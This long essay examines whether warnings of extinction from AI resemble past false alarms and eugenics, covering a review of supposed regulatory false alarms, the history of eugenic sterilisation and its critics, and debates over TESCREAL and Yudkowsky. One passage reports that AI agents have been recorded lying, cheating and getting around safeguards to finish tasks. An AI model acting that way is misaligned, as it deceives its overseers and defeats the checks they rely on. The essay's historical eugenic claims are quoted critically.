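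Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They accepted a case only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not what officials had suspected. They looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and finally journal articles.

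They accepted four of the 88:

- the American decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a disease, Southern corn leaf blight, came back
- the American campaign of 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu
- the warning label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- the reluctance of American regulators to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food

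In about a third of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner found evidence that the risk was real. In another third they judged that scientists had not settled the matter. The remaining cases were mostly alarms that never led to regulation, dangers that critics had defined too narrowly, and measures that created new risks of their own.

The swine flu campaign did the most harm of the four. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. As far as officials knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. A programme costing $135 million seemed cheap next to the flu of 1957, which had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the others thought distributing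 it would then take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the campaign. The epidemic never came, and a small number of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disease, which killed some of them.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their figures do show that the critics' lists are unreliable, but four out of 88 doesn't measure how often alarms in general prove false, because somebody had already called all 88 false. Hansen and Tickner also count an alarm as false only if a government acted on it, which excludes many alarms that were simply wrong. They leave out the claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, because no regulator acted on them. Both count as false alarms under the definition used here, and parents who believed the autism claim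 left their children unvaccinated.

Their standard also favours caution. They call an alarm false only if they are highly confident that there was no harm, but they call a risk real if part of it was real. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not known to have suffered. That damage is a fair answer to the claim that acid rain was harmless, but not to the claim that the warnings were exaggerated.

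The volume in which Hansen and Tickner published gives readers another reason to suspect a preference. In the same volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. However, Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from opponents of regulation, who had a strong incentive to choose convincing examples. The European Environment Agency had also acknowledged in its 2001 volume that regulators must weigh the consequences of being too restrictive against those of being too permissive.

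Even if the review is right about chemicals and disease, its results may not carry over to AI. Regulators seldom act until scientists have collected some evidence, so the warnings that lead to regulation already have some support. The claim that AI could cause human extinction does not have similar support. Scientists could also measure lead in blood and CFCs in air, and the harm grew with the amount, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for loss of control over AI.

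A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence who is worried about extinction concedes that the evidence on AI will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence on tobacco or climate change, but adds that a speculative argument can still be right. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, about eighty years before most scientists agreed that the earth was warming. His estimate is a better example of a correct forecast than of a warning, however, because he expected to like the warmer climate.

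The same post points out that people have already recorded thousands of cases in which AI agents lied, cheated or got around safeguards to complete a task. These are the kind of early failures one would expect if the warning were true. Chemists could infer from the ozone hole that worse damage would follow because they knew how chlorine destroys ozone and could calculate what more chlorine would do. AI researchers have no comparably good theory for predicting whether small failures of control will lead to a catastrophic one.

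## Eugenics as a movement of leading scientists

In 1883 the English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human race through selective breeding. Farmers had long bred faster horses by choosing which animals mated, and Galton thought the same method would work on people. By the 1930s, doctors in the United States, Germany and Scandinavia were sterilising people under laws meant to stop them passing on supposed defects. Many leading biologists supported eugenics, which is why people who distrust eminent scientists' warnings about AI often mention it.

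### The fear of decline

Eugenicists warned that civilisation would decline. They believed that children inherited most of their intelligence and character, and that the "unfit" were having more children than the "fit", so each generation would be less capable than the last. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes a widespread belief that crime, alcoholism, poverty and mental illness were increasing rapidly in industrial societies.

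The main worry was "feeble-mindedness". The term covered mild intellectual disability, but officials also applied it to unmarried mothers and to people who were merely poor or badly schooled. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) cites an official British report from 1929 that the number of certified "defectives" had almost doubled in two decades. Some of that increase may have come from a more thorough search, since a 1913 law required local authorities to find such people.

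Charles Davenport, who led the American eugenics movement, wrote in 1912 that if institutions kept people he considered unfit from having children for a single generation, the "crop of defectives" would fall to practically nothing.

### Goddard's Kallikak study

Henry Goddard was a psychologist at a school for children with intellectual disabilities in Vineland, New Jersey. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912) he traced the ancestors of a young woman who lived there. He invented the surname from the Greek words for "good" and "bad".

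According to Goddard, a soldier given the pseudonym Martin Kallikak had a son with a feeble-minded girl he met in a tavern during the American Revolution, and later married a respectable woman. Goddard classed 143 of the girl's 480 descendants as feeble-minded, 46 as normal and the rest as uncertain. Among the wife's 496 descendants he found doctors, lawyers and landowners, and almost nobody with a defect. He concluded that feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene, one from each parent. People with one copy are carriers, who seem normal but can pass the gene on.

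The diagnoses were unreliable. Goddard's assistants judged living relatives from a visit and dead ones from what neighbours remembered. *The Biology of Stupidity* (Barker, 1989) quotes a British government committee that dismissed Goddard's work in 1934. The committee considered his instructions to field workers so slanted that it was not surprised they found what he had told them to look for.

Even correct diagnoses would not have shown that genes were responsible, because one branch of the family grew up in poverty and the other in comfort. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan pointed out in 1925 that bad social conditions could ruin a family of average people, and that relatives share their surroundings as well as their genes.

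Barker also finds that, on Goddard's own theory, the good side of the family almost certainly carried the gene too. If Martin's son was feeble-minded because of a recessive gene, he must have inherited one copy from Martin, so Martin was a carrier. Each of Martin's seven legitimate children then had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, and the chance that none of them did was (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

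*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work on the Kallikaks. Genealogists also concluded that the supposed illegitimate son was the child of a different, married couple. Goddard had withdrawn his strongest claims about heredity by then, but scientists had been citing him for years, and the Nazis used the Kallikaks in their propaganda.

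### Who supported eugenics

British supporters founded the Eugenics Education Society in London in 1907, and it had more than 1,000 members by the First World War, including doctors, clergymen, teachers and many women. Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first international eugenics congress in 1912. He later became the first president of the Genetical Society, the professional body for British geneticists. Reginald Punnett, who succeeded him, had written in an early genetics textbook that education is to man "what manure is to the pea". R. A. Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, helped found a eugenics society at Cambridge as a student, with the economist John Maynard Keynes as its treasurer.

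William Bateson, who named the field of genetics, refused to join the Eugenics Education Society because he wanted to keep pure science separate from its applications. But Barker quotes a 1914 address in which Bateson called feeble-minded couples "social vermin" and said the state should prevent their unions.

Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910 with money from the widow of the railway magnate E. H. Harriman. The Carnegie Institution of Washington later took over the funding. The Rockefeller Foundation supported research institutes in Germany, including the one in Munich where Ernst Rüdin studied the inheritance of mental illness. Rüdin later helped write the official commentary on the Nazi sterilisation law. Hundreds of American colleges taught eugenics. Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, signed a sterilisation law as governor of New Jersey in 1911,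 and the Republican Theodore Roosevelt also supported eugenics.

Socialists supported eugenics too. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who became a Communist, thought a well-managed programme could benefit democracy. But he objected to eugenicists who opposed helping poor children, and said that science justified many American eugenic measures about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. Sweden's Social Democrats introduced sterilisation as part of their welfare state.

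The historian Daniel Kevles separates "mainline" eugenicists such as Davenport, who tended to be conservative and prejudiced about race and class, from "reform" eugenicists such as Haldane and Julian Huxley, who later popularised the term "transhumanism". In *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, the historian Diane Paul notes that estimates of scientific support depend on how one defines eugenics. Many geneticists came to reject the mainline claims about race and class, but some of the best-known critics of eugenics also supported the broader idea that society should influence who has children.

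Early support was broad but less unanimous than it looked. According to the historian Kenneth Ludmerer, every founding editor of the American journal Genetics, which began in 1916, backed the movement at some point in its early years. But Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because he thought it was claiming more than the evidence allowed, and he gave this reason only in a private letter to Davenport. Allen says that other geneticists also kept their doubts to themselves, and that most of the criticism published before 1925 appeared in academic journals that the public did not read.

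### Laws and victims

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. Courts struck down several of the early laws, so Harry Laughlin, the superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office, drafted a model law intended to survive a legal challenge. Virginia passed a law based on it in 1924, and officials chose 18-year-old Carrie Buck for a test case.

Virginia argued that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the state could sterilise her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck had done adequately at school and that her own lawyer had been working with the other side. Buck said she became pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her daughter made the school honour roll before dying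 at eight.

More states passed sterilisation laws after *Buck v. Bell*. According to *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care*, doctors forcibly sterilised almost 70,000 Americans in the early twentieth century, and the Supreme Court has never overturned the ruling. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told a religious leader in 1928 that a family member had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her, and a state hospital diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her. Forty-five years later, a boy at another Utah institution learned that doctors planned to sterilise him. He protested that he wanted children, but could do little to stop them.

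Laughlin also advised the congressional committee considering limits on immigration. He told it that southern and eastern Europeans were overrepresented in American prisons, which he took as evidence of inherited criminality. As Allen recounts, Joseph Gilman of the University of Pittsburgh found basic errors in the comparison. Laughlin had compared prisoners counted in 1921 with the 1910 census, although the immigrant population had grown since then. He had also ignored that both prisoners and recent immigrants were disproportionately men.

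The Immigration Act of 1924 limited annual immigration by each European nationality to 2% of the number living in the United States in 1890, before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000. The act also barred nearly all Asians. In the 1930s the quotas kept out many Jews fleeing the Nazis. Eugenicists gave Congress a scientific argument, but it was probably not decisive, because Congress had already set quotas in 1921, and trade unions and many voters wanted tighter ones.

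Germany went much further. In July 1933 Hitler's government passed a law, in force from January 1934, that allowed compulsory sterilisation for "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, severe alcoholism and several other conditions. Laughlin's model law was one of its precedents. Special courts of two doctors and a judge decided each case. Under the Nazis, doctors sterilised about 400,000 people, and several thousand died from the operation. From 1939 the government also organised the murder of more than 200,000 disabled people, and some of the staff involved later ran death camps in occupied Poland.

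Sweden's sterilisation law lasted from 1935 to 1975. Doctors there sterilised about 63,000 people, though historians disagree about how many of them gave real consent. In Britain, the Eugenics Society asked only for voluntary sterilisation. The House of Commons rejected its bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

### The arithmetic of hidden genes

Critics of sterilisation had a mathematical objection from 1917 onwards. Suppose a trait is recessive, and let *q* be the share of the gene's copies in the population that are harmful. If people choose partners at random with respect to the gene, a share *q*² of people will have two harmful copies and show the trait, and a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) will be carriers.

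If a recessive trait affects 1 person in 100, the frequency of its gene, *q*, is 0.1, because 0.1² = 0.01. Carriers then make up 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the population. Sterilising everyone who shows the trait still leaves 18 carriers free to have children for every person sterilised.

When only people with two harmful copies stop reproducing, the gene's frequency falls from *q* to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation. Repeating this step gives the frequency after *n* generations:

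*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *nq*₀)

Taking the reciprocal of both sides makes this easier to use, because 1/*q* simply increases by 1 in each generation. For a trait that affects 1 person in 100, 1/*q* is 10. For one that affects 1 in 100,000, it is about 316. Getting from the first to the second therefore takes about 306 generations, or more than 7,500 years at 25 years each. Progress also slows as the trait becomes rarer:

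| People with the trait | Carriers per affected person | Fall in the first generation | Generations needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 17.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61 | 6.0% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 198 | 2.0% | 216 |

Punnett published the figures in the last column in 1917, after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Starting from an estimate that 3 Americans in 1,000 were feeble-minded, he wrote that reducing the rate to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

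Punnett did not give up on eugenics. He suggested finding the carriers and restricting their reproduction as well, but nobody knew how to identify them. The plan could also have applied to most of the population. In his inaugural lecture as professor of eugenics in London, Penrose (1946) estimated that about two people in three carried at least one serious recessive defect.

Fisher replied in 1924 that Punnett's arithmetic was sound but his presentation was misleading. On the same assumptions, sterilisation would cut the frequency of a trait found in 1 in 100 people by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three. Fisher thought even these figures were too low, because feeble-minded people often had children with each other, so the people sterilised would carry a larger share of the harmful genes.

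The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article, and its president called Fisher's 17% figure one of its chief weapons. Doctors were more sceptical. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold reported that only about 5% of certified patients had parents who were also certified, so sterilising all such parents could prevent at most 5% of cases. According to Aylward and McGuire, the society dropped Fisher's number from the second edition of its pamphlet within months. The formula was correct for a trait caused by a single recessive gene, but feeble-mindedness was not such a trait.

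In their 1998 essay "Did Eugenics Rest on an Elementary Mistake?", Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer found that many geneticists understood the arithmetic and supported eugenics anyway. The American zoologist Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the calculation to the public, wrote that even if sterilisation removed only a small proportion of the harmful genes, "every case saved is a gain". One can accept the arithmetic and still conclude this only by giving almost no weight to the person being sterilised.

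### Whether the decline happened

In 1947 researchers looking for the predicted decline gave nearly every 11-year-old in Scotland the same intelligence test used in 1932. The average score had risen slightly, from about 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76. Scores on such tests kept rising in most industrial countries for decades. Better health and schooling could have hidden a small genetic decline, but the collapse that eugenicists feared did not happen.

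Sterilisation does not explain why the predicted collapse never happened. The United States sterilised fewer than one person in a thousand, far too few to affect the national average much, and no collapse occurred in Britain, which had no sterilisation law. The warning therefore counts as a false alarm rather than a prevented disaster.

### Scientists who objected

Some of the earliest scientific critics of eugenics wanted it to succeed. In 1913 David Heron, a statistician at the Galton Laboratory in London, attacked the work of Davenport and his colleagues because he feared it would discredit the cause. When two normal parents had a feeble-minded child, the Americans assumed that both were carriers and then searched the family history for relatives they could classify as defective. They were assuming the theory they claimed to be testing. Davenport carried on in the same way, and in 1919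 he announced that love of the sea was a recessive trait found in the families of naval officers.

The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed that traits were inherited instead of trying to establish it. More geneticists spoke out in the 1920s, after Laughlin's evidence to Congress and the Supreme Court's ruling had shown the movement's influence. Jennings criticised Laughlin's claims about immigrants in 1924 and explained that the same genes can produce very different people in different surroundings. Morgan argued in 1925 that nobody had defined feeble-mindedness well enough to trace its inheritance, and that social reform would probably work faster than breeding. In 1927 the biologist Raymond Pearl, formerly a prominent supporter, wrote in a popular magazine that eugenics had become a mixture of bad social science and prejudice.

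Lionel Penrose, the London professor who made the estimate about carriers, had the best evidence. In 1938 he published a study of 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and concluded that their disabilities had many different causes, some genetic and some environmental. As professor he avoided notepaper with the word "Eugenics" on it, and he eventually had the word removed from the names of his journal and department.

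Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a eugenics congress in New York in 1932 that nobody could compare people's genetic worth while some were rich and others poor. He was the main author of the 1939 statement now known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, which Haldane, Huxley and other geneticists signed. The manifesto called for roughly equal living conditions, an end to race prejudice, and access to birth control. The signatories rejected the racism and coercion of mainline eugenics but kept Galton's goal of improving human heredity. They wanted people to choose to have genetically better children, and hoped that within a few generations everyone might have the gifts of a genius.

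Professional bodies were slow to speak out. In 1934 a member of the Genetical Society proposed letting its committee comment publicly on claims about heredity, so that it could challenge Nazi statements about Jews. Haldane, then the society's president, opposed the Nazis and had supported Jewish refugees, but he worried that a protest would split the society. The members voted the proposal down ten to five. Aylward and colleagues think the society's authority might have made a difference.

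Opposition also came from outside science. The Catholic Church condemned eugenic sterilisation, and many Labour members of Parliament thought it was aimed at the working class.

### What ended the movement

Paul finds that the dates do not fit the popular account that eugenics faded as scientists learned more about genetics. Punnett published his calculation in 1917 and Heron published his criticisms earlier, but Germany, Japan and all the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation between 1933 and 1940. She thinks the economic depression helps explain these laws, since sterilising people and sending them home cost less than keeping them in institutions. Many supporters of the laws did not much care whether feeble-mindedness was hereditary, because they thought such people made bad parents in any case.

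Scientific criticism had some effect. Goddard changed his mind, although Davenport and Laughlin never did. Visiting scientists told the Carnegie Institution that the Eugenics Record Office's huge collection of family records was of little use, and the institution stopped funding the office at the end of 1939. Allen believes criticism influenced the foundations more than the public, but he cannot say how much it mattered in this case, since Davenport had retired and Laughlin was ill.

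After 1945, revulsion at Nazi crimes made eugenics much harder to defend in public, but not everyone rejected it. In 1948 Fisher wrote that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the "German racial stock" by eliminating "manifest defectives", and that he would have supported such a movement. His former pupil Edwards, in *R. A. Fisher's comment on Otmar von Verschuer in 1948*, replies that Fisher meant the gradual, voluntary removal of a harmful gene, since he had always opposed compulsory sterilisation. But the German programme was compulsory, and Fisher did not mention his opposition to compulsion in that sentence.

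Several American states kept sterilising people for decades, while other supporters of eugenics turned to population control. In the 1950s and 1960s, eminent scientists including Muller, Francis Crick and Linus Pauling again called for some control over human breeding. They worried that modern medicine was keeping harmful genes in circulation and that radiation from nuclear tests was adding new ones. Paul attributes the movement's final loss of respectability, by the mid-1970s, mainly to campaigns for civil rights, patients' rights and women's rights, which persuaded many people that the state should not decide who has children.

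Paul qualifies this explanation by noting that most of her evidence comes from famous geneticists, who may not have thought like the public, and that scientific discoveries can take decades to change people's minds. She also thinks science and values together shaped people's views of eugenics. In the 1920s, most people who understood the arithmetic of recessive genes took it as a reason to look for hidden carriers. By the 1970s, when people valued individual rights more highly, the same arithmetic seemed to prove that eugenics was futile.

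## Comparing concern about AI with eugenics

People who compare concern about AI with eugenics make three different arguments. The first is that the two movements look alike, because both had the support of eminent scientists and rich donors and both warned of a crisis. The second is that concern about AI grew out of eugenics and kept some of its values. The third is that the warnings benefit the people who give them, whether AI companies or an intellectual elite. These arguments depend on different evidence, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

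### Crichton's template

The novelist Michael Crichton made the best-known argument from resemblance in 2004, when he likened climate science to eugenics. In *Why Politicized Science Is Dangerous*, an appendix to his thriller *State of Fear*, he asks readers to imagine a theory that warns of a crisis and points to a way out. Leading scientists, politicians and celebrities support it. Philanthropists fund research at famous universities, newspapers report on the crisis, colleges teach the science, and legislatures pass laws. He then identifies the theory as eugenics, although readers expect global warming.

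Crichton then argues that eugenics had no scientific basis, and that its supporters concealed this with terms such as "feeble-minded" that they never properly defined. He says it was really a social programme, driven by racism and by fear of immigrants and undesirable neighbours, and that the scientific establishment in the United States and Germany made no sustained protest. He says he is not equating global warming with eugenics, but that "the similarities are not superficial".

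Some of his history is wrong. He writes that few people objected to eugenics, but Heron, Boas, Morgan and Pearl all published criticisms, and the House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill. He also says that nobody was a eugenicist after the war, but Fisher and Muller still were. His point about scientific institutions is better, since even in Britain the Genetical Society voted against letting its committee speak out.

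Concern about AI has most of the features Crichton describes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, warn of extinction. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) lists the donors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, co-founded research groups in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Elon Musk gave millions to each. Open Philanthropy, a foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pledged more than $15 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

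| Feature | Eugenics | Climate change | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis and a way out | Hereditary decline; control over who has children | Dangerous warming; lower emissions | Loss of control over AI; limits on building it |
| Leading scientists | Many early geneticists, with private doubts and some public critics | Nearly all climate scientists | Hinton, Bengio and others, with Yann LeCun and others opposed |
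| Donors | Carnegie, Rockefeller and Harriman money | Some foundations, but governments pay for most research | Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Laws | Compulsory sterilisation in many countries | Treaties, taxes and limits on emissions | Some safety rules for developers; no country has adopted a ban |
| Vague terms | "Feeble-minded", "unfit" | "Sustainability", in Crichton's view; temperature is well defined | "Artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" |

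### How the template did on climate change

Crichton applied the comparison to global warming more than twenty years ago, so we can now check how well it worked. The physicists Gregory Benford and Martin Hoffert replied within weeks in *Fear of reason* (2005). They complained that he had cited their own paper as proof that no known technology could halt the rise in carbon dioxide. The paper had described many technologies that needed more development. They also rejected the comparison with eugenics, calling eugenics a politically driven ideology that had more in common with the climate contrarians. That reply doesn't settle much, because each side can say that politics drives the other.

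Crichton's factual errors are better evidence. Alan Miller's review *Bad Fiction, Worse Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Crichton's 20-page bibliography omitted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main international summary of the research. Crichton also emphasized individual places that were getting cooler, although global warming is a rise in the average temperature of the whole earth. Notes from the Road's *Science versus Pseudoscience* recounts that the Antarctic researcher Peter Doran, one of Crichton's sources, wrote in The New York Times in 2006 that Crichton had misused his results on a small part of the continent.

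*State of Fear* also claimed that the NASA scientist James Hansen had overestimated future warming by 300% in his 1988 testimony to Congress. Hansen had presented three scenarios, and the 300% figure came from the one with the fastest growth in emissions. In 2019 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues found that the middle scenario, which was closest to what happened, had predicted about 50% too much warming, largely because Hansen expected people to release more methane and CFCs than they did. The world has kept warming, and according to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

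So Crichton's template fitted one theory that was wrong and another that has held up well. It also fits the warning about the ozone layer, which had the support of eminent chemists, worried politicians and an international treaty. Reassurances can have similar backing, as those about leaded petrol did from an official committee and decades of industry-funded research. Both true and false theories attract eminent supporters and generous donors, so we can learn little about the danger of AI from the fact that concern about it has attracted them too.

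Crichton's points about eugenics are more useful than his template because they concern the quality of the science. His complaint about undefined terms applies to AI. Researchers disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and warnings that depend on the term can be hard to test. But "every human being dies" is a clear enough prediction, and one can describe the danger by what a system can do, without using the term AGI.

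Some of Crichton's readers, such as Sheldon Richman in FEE's *Separate State and Science* (2005), instead took eugenics as evidence that government money corrupts research. But American eugenics relied heavily on private money. A few private donors have also paid for much of the research on extinction from AI, so people should ask whether those donors favour a particular conclusion.

### The TESCREAL argument

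The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ambition to build AGI grew out of eugenics. They made the case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper in the journal First Monday in 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance by living indefinitely or becoming far more intelligent.
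- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarianism: people will soon create an intelligence greater than their own.
- Cosmism: a modern version of an older Russian philosophy, with aims close to extropianism.
- Rationalism: here, the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning and decisions.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.
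- Longtermism: the effects of present actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The line of descent from eugenics to concern about AI starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. Two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He then did more than anyone to make existential risk an academic subject, and his work influenced effective altruists, longtermists and several founders of AI companies.

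Some of the links are direct. In the 2002 paper that introduced his definition of existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible dangers, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. Galton had feared the same thing. Bostrom did not think it a serious threat, since intelligence scores had been rising and he expected genetic engineering to arrive before any decline mattered. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people.

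DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why companies want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres think the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability survive among the people building AGI and lead to products that harm marginalised groups. They accuse companies of talking about safety and benefits to humanity "to evade accountability". They urge researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

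The TESCREAL argument applies both to people who build AI and to people who warn about it. Torres counts Altman and Musk as adherents, and also groups Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky, although Andreessen wants AI to go faster and Yudkowsky wants it to stop. If the argument counts against warnings of extinction, it counts at least as much against the companies those warnings are about. According to Globaia, a site that summarises the paper, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with the ideologies holds every view.

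The argument also raises a problem with the usual definition of existential risk, which covers the loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres objects that using this definition requires first deciding what those prospects are. Bostrom once tied them to reaching nearly the highest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Torres argues that Bostrom and his colleagues hardly consulted other traditions, such as those of Muslims, feminists or disabled people, about what makes a good future. The objection does not affect the narrower claim that AI might kill everyone.

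### Torres on Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Torres replied that year in Truthdig with *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*.

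Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they want. Readers of their book may think the two men never want superintelligence built, but a 2024 MIRI report says that never building it "would be tragic". Torres also thinks they use "extinction" in a misleading way. If *Homo sapiens* died out after creating digital successors, most people would say that humanity had gone extinct, but Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it had continued in another form. Torres calls the plan to replace ordinary people with supposedly superior beings "digital eugenics".

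Yudkowsky's own remarks support part of this. Truthdig quotes him as saying he would accept the sacrifice of all humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared for one another. He also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared doing so to choosing to have a "very crippled child". Eugenicists likewise ranked possible children by their supposed quality, and many disabled people would find his comparison offensive.

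Torres reads Yudkowsky less fairly elsewhere. Yudkowsky said that humanity does not face the choice between itself and godlike successors. In the passage about children, he said he could see the case for letting living people choose eternal youth without upgrades to their brains, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to get rid of them. He did muse about clearing people off the earth and turning it into a park, but in the quoted words he did not say that they would be killed.

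Torres nevertheless agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger, writing that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but thinks such a system is still far off. Torres also doubts that anyone could ever keep one under control, and wants a permanent ban.

Torres had taken the opposite view of the danger in the earlier article, from 2023. Torres wrote that there was no plausible account of how an AI could kill every person on earth, and that doomers who relied on technology too advanced for humans to understand were in effect appealing to magic. Both articles made much the same complaint about TESCREAL values, so the argument about eugenics cannot depend much on whether the danger is real.

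### Eugenicists who feared extinction

Harper's 2021 essay is a review of *X-Risk*, Thomas Moynihan's history of how people came to think about human extinction. Harper objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book, although eugenicists were among the keenest writers on extinction. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby declared that "eugenics is going to save the world". Fisher asked in a 1926 essay whether eugenics could solve the problem of the decay of civilisations. In 1936 Julian Huxley said that without eugenics, humanity would gradually destroy itself.

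Some of the quotations are brutal. In a 1928 lecture, the doctor Charles Bond compared poor people he considered biologically weak to cancer cells and recommended that society welcome their extinction. Others came from people with generous aims. Haldane opposed imperialism, and Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. Harper thinks this should make today's researchers more careful, because good intentions did not stop Haldane and Huxley from supporting a bad cause.

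Harper's evidence proves a historical overlap, but it is less striking than it looks. Eugenics was so popular among educated people in the 1920s that a historian of nature conservation, birth control or statistics would also find eugenicists among its pioneers. Most of the writers Harper quotes also feared bad heredity, which has nothing to do with machines. The fear of losing control to machines has a separate history. Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, based on how machines might learn.

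Harper does not think the people who study existential risk are villains. He met Moynihan on a panel and found him thoughtful and modest. Torres said in an article that Bostrom's philosophy had all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe, and Harper calls the article "rather hyperbolic."

### Replies to the argument from descent

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the correlation coefficient, which psychologists use to study whether social media makes teenagers unhappy. Fisher devised methods that medical researchers still use to analyse trials. Researchers can keep using these methods despite their inventors' politics because anyone can check the mathematics.

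The origin of a claim matters more when people cannot check the claim and have to rely on someone's judgment. People have reason to distrust advice about what is good for everyone if it comes from someone who has shown contempt for some groups. Origins also matter if the old values still influence current thinking. Gebru and Torres mostly make this kind of argument, so calling it a genetic fallacy only partly answers them. That objection is a complete answer to someone who cites the history of transhumanism as evidence that AI cannot become dangerous.

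Other critics say that the seven ideologies do not belong together. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both expect AI to change the world and think that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars, much as Democrats and Republicans both assume that citizens should vote. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share such assumptions, or who hold one of the seven beliefs, as if they held all seven, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

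*Against TESCREALISM* argues that the influence of all these ideas in the AI industry is not a good reason to group them, since supporters of the Democratic Party are also influential there and the acronym doesn't include them. Gebru and Torres can answer that they have better evidence, since many of the same people, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, have belonged to several of the movements.

Torres has conceded a point that weakens the link with older transhumanism. A Mindplex interviewer recalled that the transhumanists he knew around 2007 to 2010 talked about living longer, and rarely about sacrificing present people for imaginary future ones, and Torres said that sounded right. If so, the idea of such a sacrifice, which Torres finds most dangerous, did not simply come down from Huxley.

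Many people, including Torres, warn about AI without sharing the beliefs at issue. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who regularly attacks transhumanism.

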